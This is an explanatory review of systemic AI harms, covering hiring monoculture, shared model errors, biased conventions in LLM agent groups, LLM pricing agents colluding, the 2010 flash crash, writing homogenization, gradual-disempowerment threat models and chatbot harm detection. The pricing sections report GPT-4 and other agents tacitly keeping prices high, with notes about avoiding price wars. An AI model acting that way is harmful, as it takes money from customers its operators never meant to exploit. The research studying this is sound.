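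The researchers could, however, check whether every model would have rejected those people. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, far more than anyone had actually applied to, and every applicant passed at least 52. But nobody applies for every job. When the simulation limited people to positions linked by shared applicants to the ones they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

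The same data show that combining results can hide harm as well as reveal it. American regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as a sign of possible discrimination. Across all pymetrics positions combined, every racial group met that threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that the selection rate for Black applicants fell significantly below the threshold in 10.6% of positions. Those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

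Relying on one supplier also creates the risk that its service stops working. In May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used software from another hiring company, HireVue. Bommasani and colleagues note that a long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers at once.

### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers who share an algorithm do not necessarily hire better people as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

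In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm uses its own recruiter's ranking of the candidates or buys one produced by an algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Recruiters make independent errors, but two firms that buy the algorithm's ranking get identical lists.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. There are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm is more accurate and ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

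Suppose both firms use recruiters. The firm that goes first hires her 60% of the time. If it hires one of the ordinary candidates instead, the other firm's recruiter has a 70% chance of ranking her above the one who is left. So one of the firms hires her 60% + (40% × 70%) = 88% of the time. If both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, so both firms miss her whenever the algorithm ranks her last.

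| Rankings in use | Chance that either firm hires her | Chance for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Two recruiters | 88% | 44% each |
| One recruiter, one algorithm | 91% | 40.5% with the recruiter, 50.5% with the algorithm |
| The algorithm at both firms | 85% | 42.5% each |

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, each of two competing firms does better using a shared ranking algorithm than relying on its own recruiters, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because every driver has good reason to take it. They prove that, for any level of recruiter accuracy, some algorithm has this effect, provided the errors in the rankings meet two fairly mild conditions.

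The effect disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example, an algorithm that ranked her last only 5% of the time would do better than two recruiters, even if both firms used it. The harm is also limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, by Hedden and Raghavan (2026), cites later work on a more general model, in which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the outcome when each firm pursues its own interest, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

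### Does monoculture shut more people out?

Raghavan, who helped start this debate, now thinks critics have overstated part of the case. He and Hedden argue that monoculture need not leave more people without jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left out whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A firm that can't get its first choice hires somebody lower on the list, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by the next, even if both use the same ranking.

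Hedden and Raghavan challenge the usual reading of the simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which every firm interviews a fixed quarter of applicants and nobody is hired. Under that rule, more varied models automatically lead to more applicants getting an interview. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is of little use to someone who doesn't get the job. The pymetrics records have the same limitation, since they contain recommendations but not hires.

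Monoculture could still change who the ten people are. A single algorithm with a strong bias against one group could exclude everyone in that group, whereas 90 different algorithms seem unlikely to share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that different algorithms can also exclude a whole group, even without ranking it last, if each firm happens to prefer someone outside it. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in 90. Which system is worse for a group depends on how biased the available algorithms are, which can't be determined from theory alone.

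It might also matter if the same people lose out year after year, because long unemployment does more damage than a short spell. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a decent algorithm would keep ranking the same people last, since it should respond to new qualifications and experience. But pymetrics reuses game results for 330 days, so a real system can respond more slowly than they expect, at least within a year.

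Some applicants may gain from monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which many firms make offers at the same time. If all the firms use one ranking, anyone who gets an offer from one gets an offer from all and can take the job they like best. With varied rankings, the offers spread over more people, and each person has fewer to choose from. Peng and Garg also predict that monoculture would reduce the advantage of people with the time and money to apply widely, because a tenth application to the same algorithm adds little.

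Peng and Garg tested these predictions with Kim and colleagues in a second simulation, where 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When every firm used the same language model, successful applicants had more choice and did get jobs they liked better, but the 30 applicants who didn't find a job gained nothing from this. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job if the firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely if the firms chose at random.

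In the simulation, firms that all used one randomly chosen model hired fewer of the applicants whom human raters thought best. Firms did best with the newest models from different companies, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the fact that their errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models.

The argument from a fixed number of jobs is convincing for hiring, and Hedden and Raghavan extend it to college places and, more loosely, to loans. It doesn't apply to decisions where one person's loss doesn't benefit anyone else. If every available program misreads a cancerous mole, no other patient gets a better diagnosis. Likewise, nobody benefits when no phone system can understand a person's voice, or when every bank's fraud software flags an honest customer. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, and in areas like these the failure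 matrix measures a real loss.

### What variety is worth

Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection to monoculture more persuasive, which is that varied systems together provide more information. Several assessors with independent errors can correct one another in a way that copies of a single assessor can't, however many there are.

Variety also helps people discover which options are better. Suppose everyone chooses between two restaurants by looking at past reviews, and the better one has a bad first week. If everyone reads the same reviews, they may all avoid it and never learn of the mistake. If people belong to separate groups with separate reviews, some group will probably give it a fair trial. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a society is more likely to end up wrong about which of two options is better if it relies on a single shared record than if it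 relies on several separate ones.

The researchers add that real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately showing people some unproven options, and that some users ignore recommendations. Firms also can't all hire the same person, so some have to try candidates with less of a track record. Even so, varied systems learned more than an ordinary monoculture in their hiring simulations.

A monoculture could in principle have both advantages if its one algorithm combined many independent assessments. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that firms hired best when they all used the average of everyone's estimates, slightly less well when each used its own, and worst when all relied on one ordinary estimate. But averaging requires independent estimates, and if every firm replaced its recruiters with the same model, nobody would produce them. Different language models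 could not easily supply them either, because their errors are so similar.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that whether a developer can create variety by training several models itself depends on why the models fail. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group of qualified people with unusual careers. A training set of 1,000 randomly chosen records has a 37% chance of containing no one from that group. If it contains none, every model trained on it may reject such people, and training a hundred more models on the same records won't help. Using 5,000 records would help, because the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

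Other failures come from randomness in the training process, such as the starting values of a model's weights. Retraining on the same data can help a great deal with these. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the training method meets a technical stability condition and usually makes the correct prediction for a given person, the chance that all the models fail that person shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows. They also suggest a remedy that needs less computation: split the data in half and train one model on each half. Each model is somewhat less accurate, but the two are often less likely to fail together than two copies of one model trained on all the data.

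These proofs cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, and Cohen and colleagues list models that share a pre-trained base as a subject for further work. Foundation models are usually used this way. A hundred companies can each adapt the same model with their own data, but none of them chose the data it was first trained on.

### Do the models' errors spread to people?

People who consult AI before making up their own minds could also start to make more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect among users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters.

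Part of that 0.77 correlation comes from how Spiro measured errors. He subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any belief about the world. The figure still shows that the three models would usually have misled a user who asked them all on the same questions.

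Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they were also moving towards the truth as news came in. After Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' predictions was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. Spiro calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its "after" forecasts were the first recorded from February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and none of the three models he tested had been released. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. Spiro thinks errors are more likely to spread among people with less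 expertise, who have less reason to trust their own judgement over a chatbot's.

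## Can systems that are safe alone cause harm together or over time?

Two diagnostic programs can miss the same tumour without either affecting the other, but some harms arise only when systems interact. A shop's pricing software reacts to prices just set by a rival's software, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user, not only answer questions) read and answer one another's messages. Together, such systems can behave in ways that testing each one alone would not show. Harm can also build up over years as people and organisations hand over one task after another, each for a good reason. Researchers have reproduced the effects of interaction on a small scale. Gradual harm is much harder to test, and the most alarming claims about it rest mainly on argument.

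### How a group of agents acquires a bias

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in Science Advances in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had copies of a language model play a simple game. In each game, two agents picked at random from a group of 24 each choose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five games and is not told that it belongs to a group.

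Ashery and colleagues tried this with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the whole group ended up using a single letter, and groups of 200 did so too. Some letters won far more often than others, although any letter would have served equally well. This happened even with models that showed no preference in their first game.

To find the cause, the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M, and tracked Llama 3.1's choices game by game. It chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game and 48.7% in its second, neither significantly different from a coin toss, but 56.3% in its third. Agents usually kept a letter that had matched their partner's and dropped one that hadn't. The bias came from agents whose memories didn't clearly favour either letter. Agents that had failed with Q and then M chose M next 54.9% of the time, while those that had failed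 with M and then Q chose it 84.8% of the time. If the model had treated the letters alike, these two figures would average 50%, but they average about 70%. Each agent that chose M then made M a safer choice for its next partner, until the whole group used it.

A tester who checked one agent with an empty memory would therefore have found nothing wrong. Ashery and colleagues write that the group's bias is hard to deduce from agents in isolation, but *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* suggests it is possible with more work. In this follow-up, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a single agent was to give each response for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate a group. The simulations closely matched games between real models. So the bias exists in how a single agent reacts to certain memories, and a tester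 could find it by trying every possible memory and simulating the group.

Flint and colleagues also replaced the letters with pairs of words that carry social meaning. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed one. A single Llama agent chose "straight" more often than "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". When the words were "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across all four models, but groups favoured "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two.

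Group size also mattered. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. Above a threshold size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. A company that ran a pilot with a few dozen agents could see both outcomes and conclude that the system was roughly balanced, then deploy thousands of agents and get the same outcome every time.

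Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always used the letter the group had not adopted. In experiments with people, about a quarter of a group has to do this before everyone else switches. The share needed was as low as 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, and as high as 67% with Llama 2. An attacker who controlled one agent could therefore change the behaviour of some groups but have no lasting effect on others.

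The agents in these games were only picking words, so no one was harmed. They earned points for agreeing, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes, citing work from 1995, that such rewards produce conventions. All the agents in a group ran the same model and met at random, whereas real agents will run different models and deal mostly with regular partners. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) examines who meets whom. The games show that a group can have a bias that a normal test of its members misses. How often this happens when agents do paid work is still unknown.

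### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Higher prices do cause harm, and the agents in the next experiment had no instruction to cooperate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, a paper they last revised in August 2026, gave GPT-4 control of prices at two competing firms for 300 periods. Each unit cost 1 to make. If the firms charged p₁ and p₂, the first one sold

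q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units. The cheaper firm sells more but doesn't take every customer, and the 1 at the end stands for people who buy from neither.

If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge 1.47 and earn about 22 per period. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. Rivals find it hard to sustain that higher price because each can gain by undercutting the other. A firm that drops its price from 1.92 to 1.60 while the other stays at 1.92 raises its own profit from about 34 to about 41 and halves the other's. Human competitors usually need an agreement, or at least a credible threat of retaliation, to keep from undercutting each other.

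Each agent received the prices of the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for its next turn. It was not told the formula or that its rival was a machine, and the two could not communicate. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions repeated that goal, and another added that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, and two years later they repeated the first version with GPT-5.2.

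| | Average price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, told to focus on profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| One owner of both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 |

When the instruction stressed profit, GPT-4 agents charged even more than those in the table and earned close to what a single owner would. (Average profit doesn't always rise with average price, because firms lose money when they charge different amounts or go above 1.92.) A merchant choosing between the two wordings would have had no reason to think that one would cost customers more.

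The agents' notes suggested that concern about price wars was a reason. To check whether the notes influenced the prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the experiment, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it continue. The agent then set a higher price. Agents also tended to cut their prices for several periods after a rival's cut, which is consistent with a threat of retaliation.

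Testing one agent alone would only have shown that it was good at setting prices. In a market with no competitor, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three trials. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no. All of the merchants' customers could therefore end up paying more even if each merchant bought a competent tool in good faith.

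### Would different models compete harder?

Real competitors may buy their software from different suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four firms in a similar market and gave them the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in eleven combinations with 20 runs each. To compare markets, Lee used an index based on average profit:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

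A value of 0 means the firms earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly would. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Models in the market | Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
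| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Customers fared worst in the market that had only GPT agents. Prices there gradually rose above what a monopolist would charge, so many people stopped buying and the firms earned less than they would have by competing. An investigator who looked only for excess profits would have missed the harm.

Mixing models did not reliably make the markets more competitive. On average, the mixed markets scored 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). The market with one of each model looks much more competitive, but that result is not statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. As with shared errors, buying from different companies gives less protection than one might expect. In the mixed markets, the firms running Gemini usually kept the highest prices. Those running Claude or DeepSeek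 charged a few cents less and earned more, so the firm that pushes prices up may not be the one that profits.

Lee's data also raise doubts about the word "collusion". Every Gemini firm started at exactly 3.00 and every Claude firm at exactly 2.50, whichever models they faced. They lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them. If a rival undercut them after that, they cut their own prices only about one time in five. In four of the Gemini runs, all the firms stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, while their notes described a stable, cooperative arrangement. These agents look less like a cartel that punishes cheats than like sellers who start too high and stop adjusting too soon. The distinction makes no difference to customers, but it affects how long the high prices would last. In Lee's market,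 a firm that charges 1.50 while the other three keep to the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, and a human competitor would probably notice that opportunity.

Both experiments use simplified markets in which no new firm can enter, nobody changes the software, and the agents see every price. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market lacks many real complexities, and Lee used only the cheapest models, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Better evidence on real markets comes from older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing algorithms but not when only one had. A regulator who studied a single station's software would have missed this too.

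Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI tools for pricing, though their study did not measure the effect on customers. Competition law will have trouble with any collusion between such tools, since it generally requires an agreement between firms. Instructing the agents not to collude may not work either. In *Institutional AI* (2026), firms run by language models sold two products and divided the market between them without communicating. Lee reports that such an instruction did not reduce this behavior, but external enforcement did.

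### The flash crash of 2010

Interacting programs caused an accident in financial markets long before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American investment fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program sold contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time, according to a joint report that September by the two US regulators that investigated, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

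High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and soon tried to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster in response. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts by a method that took account of price and time. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, much of that within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a cent.

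The fund's program did what its users had set it to do. Tying sales to volume is a sensible precaution in a normal market because it stops a large seller from swamping a few buyers. It failed here because other programs were producing volume without any real demand. The exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about half an hour. Opinions still differ on how much each party contributed. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders in the same futures market with the intention of cancelling them.

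Financial authorities take the possibility of an AI-driven crash seriously. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that AI could make markets move together more and leave many firms dependent on the same few suppliers. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. None of these assessments gives a probability for an AI-driven crash, and any figure would be a guess without better data on which firms use which models for trading.

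### Is writing becoming more alike?

Some changes are harder to notice than a crash. In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4 first. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the model's ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Writers had no reason to refuse help that improved their own work, and a reader could not have noticed the loss of variety from a single story.

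Later studies found that different models themselves give similar answers. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and most of the 1,250 answers compared it to a river or a weaver. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people's writing became more alike in style when they wrote with AI, even if they used models from different companies. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay.

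These results call for some caution. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* points out that most earlier studies compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, whereas many people use AI to revise their own drafts. A study of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, the largest described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found that AI made the style simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same. That is a smaller loss than if the ideas had also become more uniform.

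Measurement is also a problem. Researchers often use a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, and then calculate the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

A value near 1 means the program rates the texts as nearly alike. But *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that this score responds first to length. If AI changes the length of people's texts, the score can change even when their ideas don't. Counting ideas, as in the essay study, partly avoids this problem.

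The loss of variety could grow if people and models keep learning from each other. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites research on "lock-in", in which people pick up a model's writing habits and their writing then trains the next model. In experiments that repeatedly trained models on AI output, the output did become less varied. Whether this happens in society depends on how much original writing people continue to produce and how carefully developers choose their training data. More uniform office emails would do little damage, but a loss of variety in research topics, which Hao and colleagues linked to AI use, would matter more.

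### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some philosophers and AI researchers believe that a long series of moderate harms could end in catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. On the decisive view, one abrupt event causes this, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources for its own goal. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

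Her account has four stages. It begins with local disturbances, such as a wave of fake videos, a leak of personal data or sudden job losses. These spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military. They then make each other worse. For example, unemployment deepens distrust of government, which makes it harder to agree on help for the unemployed. Finally, the whole system passes a threshold beyond which it can no longer correct itself. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a large total.

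Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a 2040 scenario she calls the "perfect storm". Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake content has made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven attack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts turn into wars.

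Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile system, but the trigger in her thought experiment would be among the worst disasters in history even if it hit a healthy society. The scenario is therefore better support for the claim that slow erosion could turn a severe shock into a collapse than for the claim that small harms could cause a collapse by themselves. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is closely connected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic disrupted almost every country, but it is also an example of societies recovering.

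### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and its machine-learning conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could gradually lose power without any collapse. They argue that large institutions serve people's interests partly because those institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that left its members unable to support themselves would disappear along with them.

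Next, AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. Each replacement makes sense for whoever decides on it, because a company that keeps human staff for tasks that AI does better loses business to one that doesn't, and governments fear that slowing down would leave their countries behind their rivals.

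As institutions come to need people less, people lose their bargaining power. Workers whom nobody needs gain no leverage by striking, and a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. People could still vote, but officials might rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the laws, until few humans could follow what the state was doing.

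Losses in one area then make the others harder to defend. People with less money have less influence on politics, a state that needs its citizens less does less to protect their incomes, and a culture of largely AI-made material may make both changes seem natural. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, suggests how ordinary use could contribute: if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, but produce results that reflect their own values less well, more and more important work will drift away from those values. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could eventually lose its influence for good, and perhaps the means of its survival.

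### Would people lose control without resisting?

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies in detail to the economic step. If AI does all the work, the post argues, wages disappear, but the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and pass it on. People with money would also decide which culture sells. On this view, the argument points to an extreme concentration of wealth and power among a few people, which would be terrible for everyone else but would leave some humans firmly in charge. The post estimates that all of humanity losing control while AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a disaster caused by AI that doesn't do what they intend.

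Defenders reply that ownership may protect people less than this assumes, since ordinary investors would find it hard to hold a fair share of an economy changing so fast. They could also ask what a formal owner controls if only AI can understand the business. The post describes how even the powerful might lose out, a scenario it presents as worth considering but does not call likely. In it, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who hand more control to AI come to believe whatever justifies doing so, and they get ahead of those who are careful. Fewer and fewer people want an AI that tells them unwelcome facts, so companies put less effort into making one.

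*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that giving everyone a loyal AI to represent their interests would help at the margin, but objects that states and corporations also have power and goals of their own. If they have AI too, and can afford more of it, individuals may be no stronger relative to them than before.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues account for how people react. He argues that in their accounts, feedback only makes things worse and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, as they have with earlier technologies. This seems a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends, and the lawsuits, bills and public disputes over AI in 2026 are hard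 to reconcile with general passivity. Jedlička still thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself set off major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

Slow harms should also be easier to correct than sudden ones, but only if somebody is measuring them and has the power to act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats slowness as a reason to put off work on the problem, since people will understand it better once it begins and will have more capable AI to help them. The flash crash offers some support, because regulators responded with new rules that pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far. However, they had a shocking event to respond to and a clear record of every trade. Greenhouse gases are a less encouraging precedent, because people have had decades to respond and have understood the mechanism for most of that time, but each emitter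 has had a reason to continue.

Under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and also every realistic means of regaining it. A country where AI drafts all the laws does not meet the second condition if its parliament can still dismiss the system and govern without it. But it would come closer each year that no official learned to draft laws.

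### What the experiments say about catastrophe

The experiments support some steps in these arguments much better than others. The naming game and the pricing markets confirm that systems can together produce outcomes that nobody asked any of them for. In Kasirzadeh's terms, they are evidence for the stage at which effects spread and combine. But the pricing agents fit the critics' account at least as well as Kulveit and colleagues' account, because where the agents succeeded, they moved money from customers to the firms' human owners.

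On the cultural step, the studies of writing make it plausible that culture will change in a direction nobody chose as AI produces more of it. They don't establish that culture will become hostile to human interests, and a shift to a plainer, more uniform style is a much smaller change.

Neither group of experiments tests whether such changes can become irreversible, which is the difference between a serious social problem and an existential one. Researchers switch off a laboratory market after 200 or 300 periods. To test irreversibility, they would have to study organisations that have delegated a task to AI for years and find out whether those organisations could take it back. That would depend on whether they still employ people who know how to do the task, what taking it back would cost, and whether they could stay competitive while doing so.

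## How well can these harms be detected after release?

Once a model is in use, its developer can see from conversation records what people ask it, and anyone can read what users write about the product online. OpenAI, Anthropic and a group at the University of California, Berkeley have each searched this kind of data for signs of harm. Most of their results are prevalences, meaning the share of users, conversations, messages or posts in which something occurs. It is hard to estimate the prevalence of a rare event accurately, and harder to determine how much of it the chatbot caused.

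### OpenAI's count of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so the shares cannot simply be added. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society converted the first two shares into 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

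These figures describe the users' condition but don't measure ChatGPT's effect on it. People become psychotic or suicidal without ever using a chatbot, and someone who mentions a suicide plan to ChatGPT and receives a crisis line number may be better off. To judge ChatGPT's effect, an outsider would need to know how many of these users got a bad reply. OpenAI reports only that updates cut such replies by an estimated 65%, both in real conversations about suicide and in those about severe mental illness. It doesn't give the rate before or after, so bad replies could have fallen from 30% of replies to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%.

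Experts also disagree about what a bad reply is. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 of the models' replies for OpenAI, and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI gives no equivalent figure for agreement on which users are in crisis. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that question. Pairs of clinicians read 185 written accounts of people who had come to harm while using chatbots, and rated whether each account described delusions. The two clinicians gave the same rating 71% of the time. The accounts were short and written after the event, which made the task harder, but a program that scans chat messages also has to work with fragments.

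### Why a good detector miscounts rare events

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that this is exactly right, and that a detector flags 99% of the true cases and passes 99% of all other messages. On a million messages, it would produce these results.

| | True cases | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
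| Passed | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged messages, or about 1%, are true cases. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If π is the prevalence, s the share of true cases that the detector flags, and f the share of other messages that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are correct is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is tiny, there are so many ordinary messages that mistaken flags far outnumber correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

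A company can check flagged messages with a second detector. If that detector were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about half of the messages that both flagged would be true cases. But language models make many of the same errors, so a second model might also mistake a novelist's draft about a paranoid detective for a real request for help.

The base-rate problem distorts estimates of prevalence as well. An analyst who simply counted the flags would report a prevalence of 1%, which is a hundred times too high. She could correct for the expected mistakes with the formula

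π = (flagged share − f) / (s − f),

which gives the right answer if she knows f exactly. Suppose she is slightly wrong. If f is really 1% and she believes it is 0.99%, her estimate is two in 10,000, double the truth. If she believes it is 1.01%, her estimate falls just below zero. To measure f to within a hundredth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, she would need people to check nearly four million ordinary messages by hand.

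OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty, comparing its detector to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. It also chose to tolerate some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Its detector may be far better than the test in the example, but the company didn't publish what share of its flags were correct or what share of true cases it caught. Readers therefore can't correct the 0.07% figure or tell whether the true share is half or twice that.

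### How Clio searches conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic's researchers published more about their method in *Who's in Charge?*, written with colleagues at the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. The paper covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Having people read private conversations would be intrusive and slow, so the researchers used Clio, a tool that has language models read them instead.

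First, a small model discards conversations irrelevant to the question, such as routine programming. A larger model then rates each remaining conversation on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe, and writes a short description of what the user and the chatbot did. Finally, a program turns the descriptions into vectors and groups similar ones, and a model summarises each group, using illustrative phrases instead of real quotations. The researchers read the summaries and count the ratings.

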